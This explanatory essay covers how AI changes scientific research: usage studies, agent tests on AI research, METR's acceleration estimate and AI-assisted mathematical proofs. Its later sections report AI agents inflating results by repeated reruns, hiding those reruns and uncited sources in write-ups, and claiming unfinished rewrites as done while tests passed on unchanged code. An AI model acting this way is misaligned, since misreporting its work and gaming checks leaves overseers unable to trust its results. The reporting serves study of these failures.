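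| Discovery | Development | Benefit per month if she publishes everything | Benefit per month if she drops weak projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 1 month | 4 months | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| 1 month | 1 month | 3.50 | 3.33 |

In this example, the scientist at first does slightly better by publishing everything. Once AI cuts discovery to a month, she should drop the weak projects. If AI then cuts development to a month too, she should go back to publishing them.

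Duede and colleagues expect AI to make researchers choosier about projects in some technical fields, where it helps them find the best ones. In fields that depend on fieldwork, where AI mostly speeds up analysis and writing, researchers may publish a larger share of what they investigate. That could be an improvement. For example, if an ecologist has unpublished data from many lakes where phosphorus made no difference, other ecologists would benefit from seeing it, even though each study would make a dull paper.

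### Less thorough papers, more science

Duede and colleagues conclude that AI pushes researchers "to do more, less well". But the total can rise even when each paper gets worse, as we can see by making all projects equal. Suppose each is worth 1 unit, so that Ines never abandons any, and that thoroughness follows a simple curve:

z(b) = 1 − exp(−b)

Her rate of return is then

λ = (1 − exp(−b)) / (s + a + b)

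Another moment of discretionary work adds exp(−b), so she should stop when exp(−b) equals λ. Substituting this into the formula and rearranging gives

exp(b) = 1 + s + a + b

The best b is about 1.51 if discovery and required work together take 2 units of time, and about 1.15 if AI cuts that time to 1 unit. The table also shows what happens if AI doubles the speed of discretionary work, or of everything.

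| What AI speeds up | Discretionary time per paper | Thoroughness | Papers in 100 units of time | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.51 | 78% | 28.5 | 22.2 |
| Discovery and required work | 1.15 | 68% | 46.6 | 31.8 |
| Discretionary work | 0.97 | 86% | 33.7 | 28.8 |
| All three stages | 0.75 | 78% | 57.1 | 44.4 |

When discovery and required work are both faster, thoroughness falls from 78% to 68%, but Ines publishes 63% more papers and produces 43% more benefit in the same time. No speed-up can lower the total benefit in this model, because a researcher could always keep her old habits and finish sooner.

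The last row further weakens the pessimistic conclusion. If AI speeds up every stage equally, Ines makes the same choices as before and works faster. Papers become less thorough only if AI helps more with finding and publishing results than with improving them. That imbalance isn't obvious, because an AI agent that can write a manuscript can often run extra statistical tests too. It is more likely for Ines, because an agent can format her paper but can't collect another spring of samples.

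However, λ measures only the benefit to the researcher and leaves out the burden her papers place on other people. Suppose Ines had kept her thoroughness at 78% after AI cut discovery and required work. She would have published 39.9 papers instead of 46.6, with a total benefit of 31.1 instead of 31.8. By being less thorough, she gains only about 2% in benefit, and other people have nearly seven more papers to review and read. If that burden is more than about 0.11 units per paper, science would be better off with fewer, more thorough papers.

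The smooth curve may also misrepresent what the extra work does. Duede and colleagues count ruling out plausible counter-examples as discretionary, and for Ines that could mean sampling lakes without farms. If fertiliser caused the blooms after all, a paper without that check would be wrong, rather than worth 68% of a good one. But somebody else may already have data from such lakes, so an early, incomplete paper could lead to the answer sooner than a thorough one published two years later.

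In the model, time is the only scarce resource, and journals and funders don't change their rules. If journals began to require certain checks that are now discretionary, authors could no longer skip them. Longer required work also makes researchers choosier, so they would submit fewer weak papers.

### Seven hours a week

We can't tell from the model which stage AI speeds up most. For that we need to know how scientists use AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of this in the autumn of 2026, looking at their own products. All the figures for time saved are the scientists' own estimates, which are a poor guide to actual speed.

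*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Google, Google DeepMind and researchers at MIT, draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, publication data on more than 2,600 specialised scientific AI models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half of those surveyed used AI every day. On average, respondents reported saving just under seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

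Scientists surveyed by OpenAI gave estimates that sound much larger. They thought work of the same quality would take about 1.9 times as long without AI, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study. The figure was 2.83 for research software and 1.35 for administration.

The two results are compatible if scientists use AI for only part of the week. At a ratio of 1.9, eight hours of work with AI would take 15.2 hours without it, a saving of about seven hours. A scientist can therefore be nearly twice as fast on the tasks she does with AI but still do far less than twice as much science overall.

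"More research" could also mean either of Ines's options, sampling more lakes for the current paper or starting another one. The growth in preprints suggests that many researchers choose new papers, but it doesn't show that their papers have become less thorough. In the example above, output rises in every case, including the one where thoroughness improves. A better test would be to count the robustness checks and follow-up experiments in similar papers that the same authors wrote before and after they began using AI, and to count how many of their pilot studies they published.

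### The tasks scientists give to AI

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. The researchers used a language model to sort the sessions by task, then compared the results with estimates of how scientists divide their research time. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) and a Korean summary by 박 (2026), *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

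| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Writing takes up twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of research time, and drafting manuscripts was the most common single task on both products. Much of this is required work in Duede and colleagues' sense, so it's some evidence for the case in which researchers become less choosy and less thorough. Data analysis is harder to place because the label covers different kinds of work. If Ines asks Claude to analyse her phosphorus readings, she could be looking at early data (discovery), making a figure for the paper (required work) or checking whether the result holds without her two strangest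 lakes (discretionary work).

These shares are approximate because sessions vary in length and the estimates of research time come from a database built with a language model. In a test on 5,000 artificial conversations, the classifier identified the exact task 69% of the time. As 박 explains, the study's main correlations hardly changed when the researchers kept only sessions the classifier was confident about, so the broad pattern is more dependable than the figures for single tasks.

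The study also surveyed 528 scientists, mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences. They ranked coming up with ideas and hypotheses as the activity most important to their results, followed by gathering data. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes this as scientists not using AI on the problems they find hardest. But the scientists ranked activities by importance, and an important task, such as sampling the right lake in the right week, needn't be hard.

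Scientists used Claude more for the tasks that AI is good at. The fifth of tasks that a language model had rated most suitable for AI made up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of researchers' time, and four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. Scientists hardly used Claude for the lowest-rated fifth, which includes most physical tasks. This is a sensible way to use the tool, but it limits how much faster a whole project can go.

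If AI doubled the speed of everything except gathering data, which takes 28.6% of research time, a project would go about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would go only 3.5 times as fast. The limit varies a lot between fields, since AI can collect some kinds of data online, while an ecologist may spend far more than 28.6% of her time collecting data.

Anthropic's scenarios also depend on how much of a field's work is physical. In statistics and computer science, research output would roughly double with current AI abilities, and rise 15- or 16-fold if AI did every step that isn't physical. The researchers say these figures follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

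### Where the ideas come from

OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. It found that 68% of them had used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, which seems to conflict with the small share of Claude sessions about ideas. But 智东西 notes that a scientist needed only three such messages to be counted. Participants sent about 320 messages on average, so the 68% could include scientists for whom only about 1% of messages were about ideas. Scientists may also come up with ideas during sessions that Anthropic's classifier labelled as data analysis or writing.

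Scientists who were still looking for a direction often asked ChatGPT to propose something to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually brought the question or idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Scientists asked for a research question in about 23% of all messages about ideas, for improvements to an existing idea in 36%, and for help with a specific problem in 35%.

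So most of these scientists still chose what to study themselves. But when scientists ask ChatGPT to evaluate an idea, the request reveals which idea they favour, which makes a sycophantic answer more likely.

*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Liao told Nature it is still unknown how many of the AI's ideas end up in final papers and what wider effects they have. A message log records that someone asked for an idea, but not whether they tested it or whether it was right.

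Still, 98% of OpenAI's respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Asked about an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, half expected it to take four to seven years with AI, and about 22% expected three years or less. In mathematics and statistics, 31% chose three years or less, compared with 10% in engineering, which fits the idea that physical work will limit the gains. Of the reasons respondents gave for their answers, 52% concerned finishing tasks faster and 23% concerned finding more promising questions. These are forecasts by people who had signed up for an AI plan.

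### Checking answers and testing hypotheses

Some of the time AI saves goes into checking its work. On average, scientists in OpenAI's study asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did this more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. In the survey, 45.4% of respondents named the time needed to check and correct answers as a difficulty, making it the most commonly named one.

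Liao and colleagues reasonably take the follow-ups as a sign that scientists stay involved in the work, but follow-ups are a poor measure of checking. A scientist who runs the code herself, or opens the paper that ChatGPT cited, may send no further message. Another might ask ChatGPT whether it's sure and accept the reply, which would count as a follow-up but provide little protection against a mistake.

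Zhicheng Lin of Yonsei University in South Korea, who studies how research works, was surprised that scientists used ChatGPT mainly to work faster and to develop and expand ideas. البيان's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports that Lin had expected more use of it to improve the quality of reports and the accuracy of results. In the model, such improvements would mostly be discretionary work, the only stage where a speed-up makes papers more thorough. Scientists could therefore change the outcome by using their existing tools differently. For example, Ines could have an agent look for errors in her analysis instead of having it draft another introduction.

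The scientists in Google's survey also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This can happen when AI speeds up only part of the discovery stage. Suppose Ines needs one week to think of a hypothesis and twelve weeks of sampling to find out whether it looks promising. If AI supplies the hypothesis immediately, discovery takes only 8% less time. If it supplies fifty hypotheses, she must either do 600 weeks of sampling or choose which ones to test.

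A backlog of ideas can be useful to a researcher, because the best of fifty may be better than the only one she would have had alone, but only if she can identify it before she starts fieldwork. In the experiments on research proposals, expert ratings poorly predicted how ideas fared when people carried them out, so she might not gain much from the extra choice. AI would help her more if it could rule out hypotheses using data others have already collected.

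Scientists in the same survey also reported a shift towards safer questions. Duede and colleagues' model can't explain this shift because it doesn't include a choice between safe and risky projects. One possible reason is that researchers are drawn to topics with plenty of data, which other people have usually studied already. Messeri and Crockett feared that researchers wouldn't notice such a narrowing, but at least some of these scientists evidently did. Respondents also reported more insights from other fields, so scientists may be reading more widely while choosing safer projects.

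### The materials study that MIT disavowed

One study seemed to offer much better evidence than surveys and message logs. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released a paper about 1,018 scientists at the materials laboratory of a large American company. According to the paper, the company had given an AI tool to randomly chosen teams at different times. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents, and spent less of their time thinking up materials and more of it judging the AI's suggestions. The paper therefore appeared to measure discoveries and how scientists spent their time, without relying on their impressions of their own speed.

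In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Toner-Rodgers had already left the university. People still quote the 44% figure, often without mentioning any of this. It should not be used as evidence for or against AI helping materials scientists, because the data are untrustworthy.

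## AI agents set to do AI research

Unlike Ines's fieldwork, experiments in AI research mostly run on computers, so an agent can in principle have the idea, test it and write the paper by itself. In two tests in 2026, agents given whole research projects did the engineering but discovered little. Yet METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is probably the main reason.

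### A training method the models had never seen

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, asked agents to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training on text. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the agents' results with those of a recent human-invented method that the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips used to train models. This cost thousands of dollars. The agents had no internet access and had to beat a strong existing method.

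The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from the January 2026 paper *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). A model that learns by trial and error often gets a single score for a whole answer, which doesn't tell it where it went wrong. SDPO gives it more detailed guidance, as *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) explains:

1. The model answers a question.
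2. It receives feedback, such as a correct solution.
3. The same model, now with the feedback in view, goes back over its answer and calculates new probabilities for each token.
4. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the new ones.

Training tries to minimise the total difference between the two sets of probabilities:

Loss = sum over all tokens of KL(p ‖ q)

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all possible next tokens w of p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

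Here p is the model's probabilities without the feedback and q is its probabilities with it. Suppose the model made a sign error in a calculation. Without the feedback, it gave "plus" 0.9 and "minus" 0.1, and with the feedback it gives them 0.2 and 0.8. That token adds about 1.15 to the loss, while a token where p and q are equal adds nothing. Training therefore concentrates on the mistake and doesn't require a stronger model as a teacher.

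Neither agent invented a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the permitted part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

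Asking an agent to make a discovery that has been withheld from it is a strong test of insight, because an improvement is known to be possible and the agent can't have read the answer. The agent is judged by how well the trained model performs, not by how exciting the idea sounds, so it could also have passed with a completely different invention that worked as well as SDPO.

The test covered only one task, though, and it set a high bar. Epoch picked a paper that had succeeded, and many human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. The agents clearly fell short of a good paper, but a typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might have too.

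### Results that looked better than they were

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, and luck typically moves each run's score up or down by a point. The best of ten runs would score about 51.5 on average, so anyone who saw only that run would think the method worked.

The agents' transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described in detail methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods were based on. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was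 confusion. Either way, people had to check every result, which uses up some of the time agents are supposed to save.

### Newer models that knew the answer

Before Epoch finished its write-up, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Both did better than the earlier models, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of memorising its details. Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial version of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its own write-up, although it had searched for the name in the code it started with. Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether it could have invented the method.

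The newer models' failures are easier to interpret. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results, even though the method works. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of these models matched the paper's score, so having the right idea wasn't enough. In the original test, an agent could have thought of something as good as SDPO and dropped it after a poor first attempt.

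Epoch plans to repeat the test, but it will need a new discovery each time, because later models will have read about this one.

### Two unpublished papers

Many research questions don't come with a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was how to describe and control a language model's personas. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving a different kind of data than before. For example, someone using a model trained on lake data from dry years might need a warning before relying on it in a wet year.

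The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model usage, separate GPU credits and full internet access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to patch one software bug. They also gave the agents an extra day and asked for more readable papers. This went better than the team's collaborators had expected. Of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand, nine thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

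The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers:

| | Paper on personas | Paper on changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Main objections | Hand-picked traits, a small training set with little justification, a possibly circular measure | A sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts, no original positive contribution, too little validation |
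| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the original paper | 52 | 69 |

Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, objected most strongly to its logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Both reviewers found the writing dense and struggled to tell what mattered. Both papers were also over the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

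### Good hypotheses, dropped too soon

Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them when the results were poor. They tried their most ambitious ideas first, so they were left with the least interesting ones. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one in the more than 100 hours it had left.

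More criticism didn't help the agents produce good papers. The AI reviewer built into their set-up never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision, and AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. These results don't show that AI is better at judging research than at doing it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

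Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Sol also ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new, though it managed its budget differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. The similar outcome makes it less likely that the first agents failed only because of their software.

It also complicates Epoch's finding about inflated results. Sol hid its reruns in Epoch's test, but here it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. The Opus agents didn't hide or misrepresent their experiments either. Perhaps agents are more likely to exaggerate when they are trying to raise a number than when they can write a paper about what didn't work, but this is a guess based on a handful of runs.

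The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the scores were far below the threshold for acceptance, and the team released its reviews so that others could check them. Two papers can't represent AI research as a whole, which is a bigger limitation. The team also couldn't test Fable 5 fairly, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch's test as well.

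Reviewers have accepted AI-written papers. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop, and the company Intology reported that a major language-research conference had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi. Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

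### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates:

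| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach the maximum score. METR has a similar problem with its own tests of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are becoming harder to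 measure.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the missing parts include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the full report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump rather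 than a lasting acceleration, a reading that becomes untenable only when the internal models are included.

The redactions are a good reason to be less certain than METR, but not to dismiss its conclusion. METR took no payment from Anthropic and publicly criticised the redactions, although it depends on companies for this kind of access. METR also says much of the redacted evidence is ambiguous, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

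### What a doubling would require of researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. A model's abilities depend on both computing power and the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose computing power contributes growth of c a year and better methods contribute s. To double the total while c stays the same, growth from better methods must rise to

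2(c + s) − c = 2s + c

That is 2 + c/s times the old rate. If c is between s/2 and s, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it came from AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, a simple model of the rate of improvement is

Rate = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

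With the same computing power, doubling or tripling the rate takes four to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. In that case, AI would be helping Anthropic's researchers as much as if they had ten working days for every actual day.

The range of four to nine depends heavily on the assumptions. It would fall to roughly three to five if labour mattered twice as much as computing power. Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but this is weak support, since people often misjudge how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for problems including its small sample and how it framed its questions.

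### How progress can speed up when agents rarely invent

An agent that can't carry out a project alone can still be very useful to a person who can. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two members of Kirgis's team, uses Amdahl's law to explain how the parts of a project that AI can't do limit its overall speed:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

If AI makes half the work of a research project 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes 1.98 times as fast. A company could therefore almost double its pace with agents that write code and run experiments very quickly but never choose a good research question.

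This explanation doesn't fit well with Cotra's estimate. By the same formula, a tenfold gain in labour would require AI to speed up more than nine tenths of what researchers do, which would probably include some of the thinking. So either the gain in labour is smaller than Cotra estimates, or AI helps people choose and judge ideas even though it does this badly alone. The second is quite plausible. A researcher who can test an idea in an afternoon rather than a month doesn't need to be as good at guessing which idea will work. She can also tell an agent that its dataset is too small, which might have rescued some of the hypotheses that Kirgis's agents gave up on.

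Some progress doesn't require much invention. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch project, an agent repeatedly changes a small model's training code and keeps whatever works better. The improvements were real, but some came from adjusting settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol, given a brief prompt, chose a training configuration, selected GPUs and ran the training script for another OpenAI model. This could save researchers weeks of work without producing any new method. Still, a small change that reliably improves training is a minor insight, and many such changes together could matter more than an occasional invention like SDPO.

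METR's measure also favours agents because it covers well-specified tasks, the kind of work they do best. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it's unclear how far the findings apply to messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

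METR's other findings agree with those of Epoch and Kirgis's team. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If AI could make such contributions alone, people would no longer have to supply the ideas, and Amdahl's law would impose a much weaker limit.

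### Work that proves less useful than it seemed

Even with a person in charge, progress can be hard to judge. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes projects that seem to be going well until it becomes clear that the AI has achieved much less than it appeared to. Greenblatt mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on very difficult tasks. The models frequently claimed to have finished when they hadn't, played down problems, and sometimes cheated without making this clear.

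In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that its tasks could run side by side and stop partway through. The model added new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested code that hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described keeping the old versions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the rewrite, it admitted it hadn't.

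A second AI can check the work, but it may accept the first one's account. On another project, Greenblatt had several agents try to raise a score and then asked a model to combine their approaches. One agent had blatantly cheated. The model had recognized the cheating and reported it as soon as Greenblatt asked, but its summary hadn't made this clear, and Greenblatt had already spent time improving the combined version. AI reviewers did better when their instructions named the kind of cheating to look for. The reviewers in Kirgis's study may have had an easier task, since the papers they read reported their failures fairly honestly.

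Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. If the grader can't tell whether the work is complete, a model can earn a higher score by leaving out a difficult part than by attempting it and visibly failing. If failed tests lower the score, the model may learn to write tests that are sure to pass. Just as preference training can reward flattery, this kind of grading rewards the appearance of success. Greenblatt thinks the models have picked up habits that scored well in training, and doubts that they are deliberately sabotaging the work.

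These are guesses based on how the models behave, as Greenblatt acknowledges, and some of the failures could just come from a lack of ability. Greenblatt's tasks were also unusually hard, and other people found these problems milder in OpenAI's Codex. But Epoch's test provides some independent support, since newer models from two companies also oversold their results in it.

In April, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be much less severe within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, but expected them to persist where even experts disagree about what good work looks like. It's too early to judge that forecast. Greenblatt also seems to have underestimated how much AI would speed up work this year, predicting 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz, while METR estimates about two. Agents can evidently be frustrating on work that is hard to check while greatly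 speeding up other work.

Greenblatt compares the milder experience with "AI psychosis", in which people wrongly come to believe they have achieved something important. Allan Brooks's belief in his new mathematics is an extreme case. A researcher with a working program and results has better reasons for optimism than Brooks did, but may still be relying on the AI's description of what those results show.

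### Research on making AI safe

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of it is hard to check. Some alignment researchers fear that AI will produce safety proposals that are convincing but wrong. If one became the accepted standard, people might overlook better ideas and build much more powerful systems in the mistaken belief that they were safe.

An AI that produces plausible nonsense could still bring dangerous systems closer, because ideas for making AI more powerful are easier to test than ideas for making it safe. One objection is that such an AI is simply weak, and that if its safety ideas don't work, its ideas for making AI more powerful shouldn't either. But a developer can try a hundred changes to a training method and keep the five that help, while no quick experiment can show whether a safety measure will still work on a system far more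 capable than today's. The combination of faster progress on well-specified tasks and weak open-ended research roughly fits this argument, although neither METR nor Kirgis's team compared safety ideas with other ideas.

Another objection is that people already believe in bad safety proposals without AI's help. They do, but AI could produce many more, and make them harder to tell from good ones. People also disagree about the remedy. A model that reasons more reliably would help safety researchers, but it would also help everyone else build more powerful AI, so safety researchers might not gain any time. It would at least be useful if models flagged uncertain answers. Greenblatt almost never saw them flag doubts about the quality of their own work.

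AI has had some success in alignment research. The agent that studied personas produced one result that interested the original authors. Researchers already knew that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that this didn't happen when it trained a model only on the style of such answers.

Kirgis and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes a larger success by Wen and colleagues (2026). Several agents worked in parallel on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The agents' methods did better than those in a limited human comparison. A computer could score every attempt by how well the stronger model performed, so the agents could discard whatever failed. People had to decide that this score was worth improving, and it's still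 uncertain whether a method that works between two of today's models would work between a person and a far more capable AI.

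## Mathematics after the AI proofs of 2026

In mathematics, a computer can check a finished result completely, so nobody has to rely on an agent's description of its own work. Mathematics also provides the strongest evidence that AI produces new knowledge. In November 2026, mathematicians and AI companies announced AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, of a conjecture about quantum computers and of the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. All three results are true and nobody knew them before. Mathematicians disagree about how much people have learned from such proofs beyond the fact that the theorems are true.

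### How a computer checks a proof

A mathematician usually writes a proof for other mathematicians, who fill in the small steps and decide whether they are convinced. In Lean, the most popular language for machine-checked proofs, no steps are left to fill in:

1. Somebody writes the statement of the theorem in Lean, using definitions from a library such as Mathlib.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof as code.
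3. Lean compiles the code into a long series of elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. A single wrong step is enough for it to reject the proof.

Lean's kernel receives only the theorem's statement and the steps of the proof. It has no information about the user, and nobody trained it on users' approval. If Allan Brooks had asked ChatGPT to prove one of his claims in Lean, ChatGPT might have replied just as enthusiastically, but the kernel would have rejected any proof of a false claim.

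Passing such a check is far better evidence that a proof is correct than praise is. If 1% of proposed proofs are correct, and a checker accepts all of those but only one in a million incorrect ones, then a proof it accepts has a 99.99% chance of being correct.

This test used to take too much work for most research. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Ines can't test her lake theory this way, because whether phosphorus sets off the blooms doesn't follow from definitions.

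### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. A formula called the logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. For a million, it gives about 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. One equivalent form of the hypothesis is that, for every x from 2,657 upwards,

|P(x) − li(x)| < √x × log x / (8π)

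Here P(x) is the number of primes up to x, and log is the natural logarithm. When x is one million, the right-hand side is about 550, so the error of 130 is well within the limit. A computer can test the formula only one x at a time, so showing that it holds for every x requires a proof.

Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The hypothesis is that all the important points where this function equals zero lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if true, the hypothesis gives the best possible control over the count of primes.

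Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left all the mathematics to the model. It didn't succeed, but in August 2026 it proved that more than 66% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. The previous proven figure was about 42%.

Claude and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, collaborated on the full proof, which was released on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of Alpöge's account. The proof descends from an argument that Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov counted points by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero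 at every point, there can be at most ten points.

Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers because they depend on differentiation, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the hypothesis. Claude then suggested a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would replace one repeat of a zero, and a sum over the numbers up to X would need about √X lifts. Alpöge describes this as one of dozens of surprises and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

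The human chose the approach, and the AI supplied much of the technical argument and at least one central idea. This division of credit is self-reported, and people who work closely with a chatbot can misremember who thought of what, though that doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

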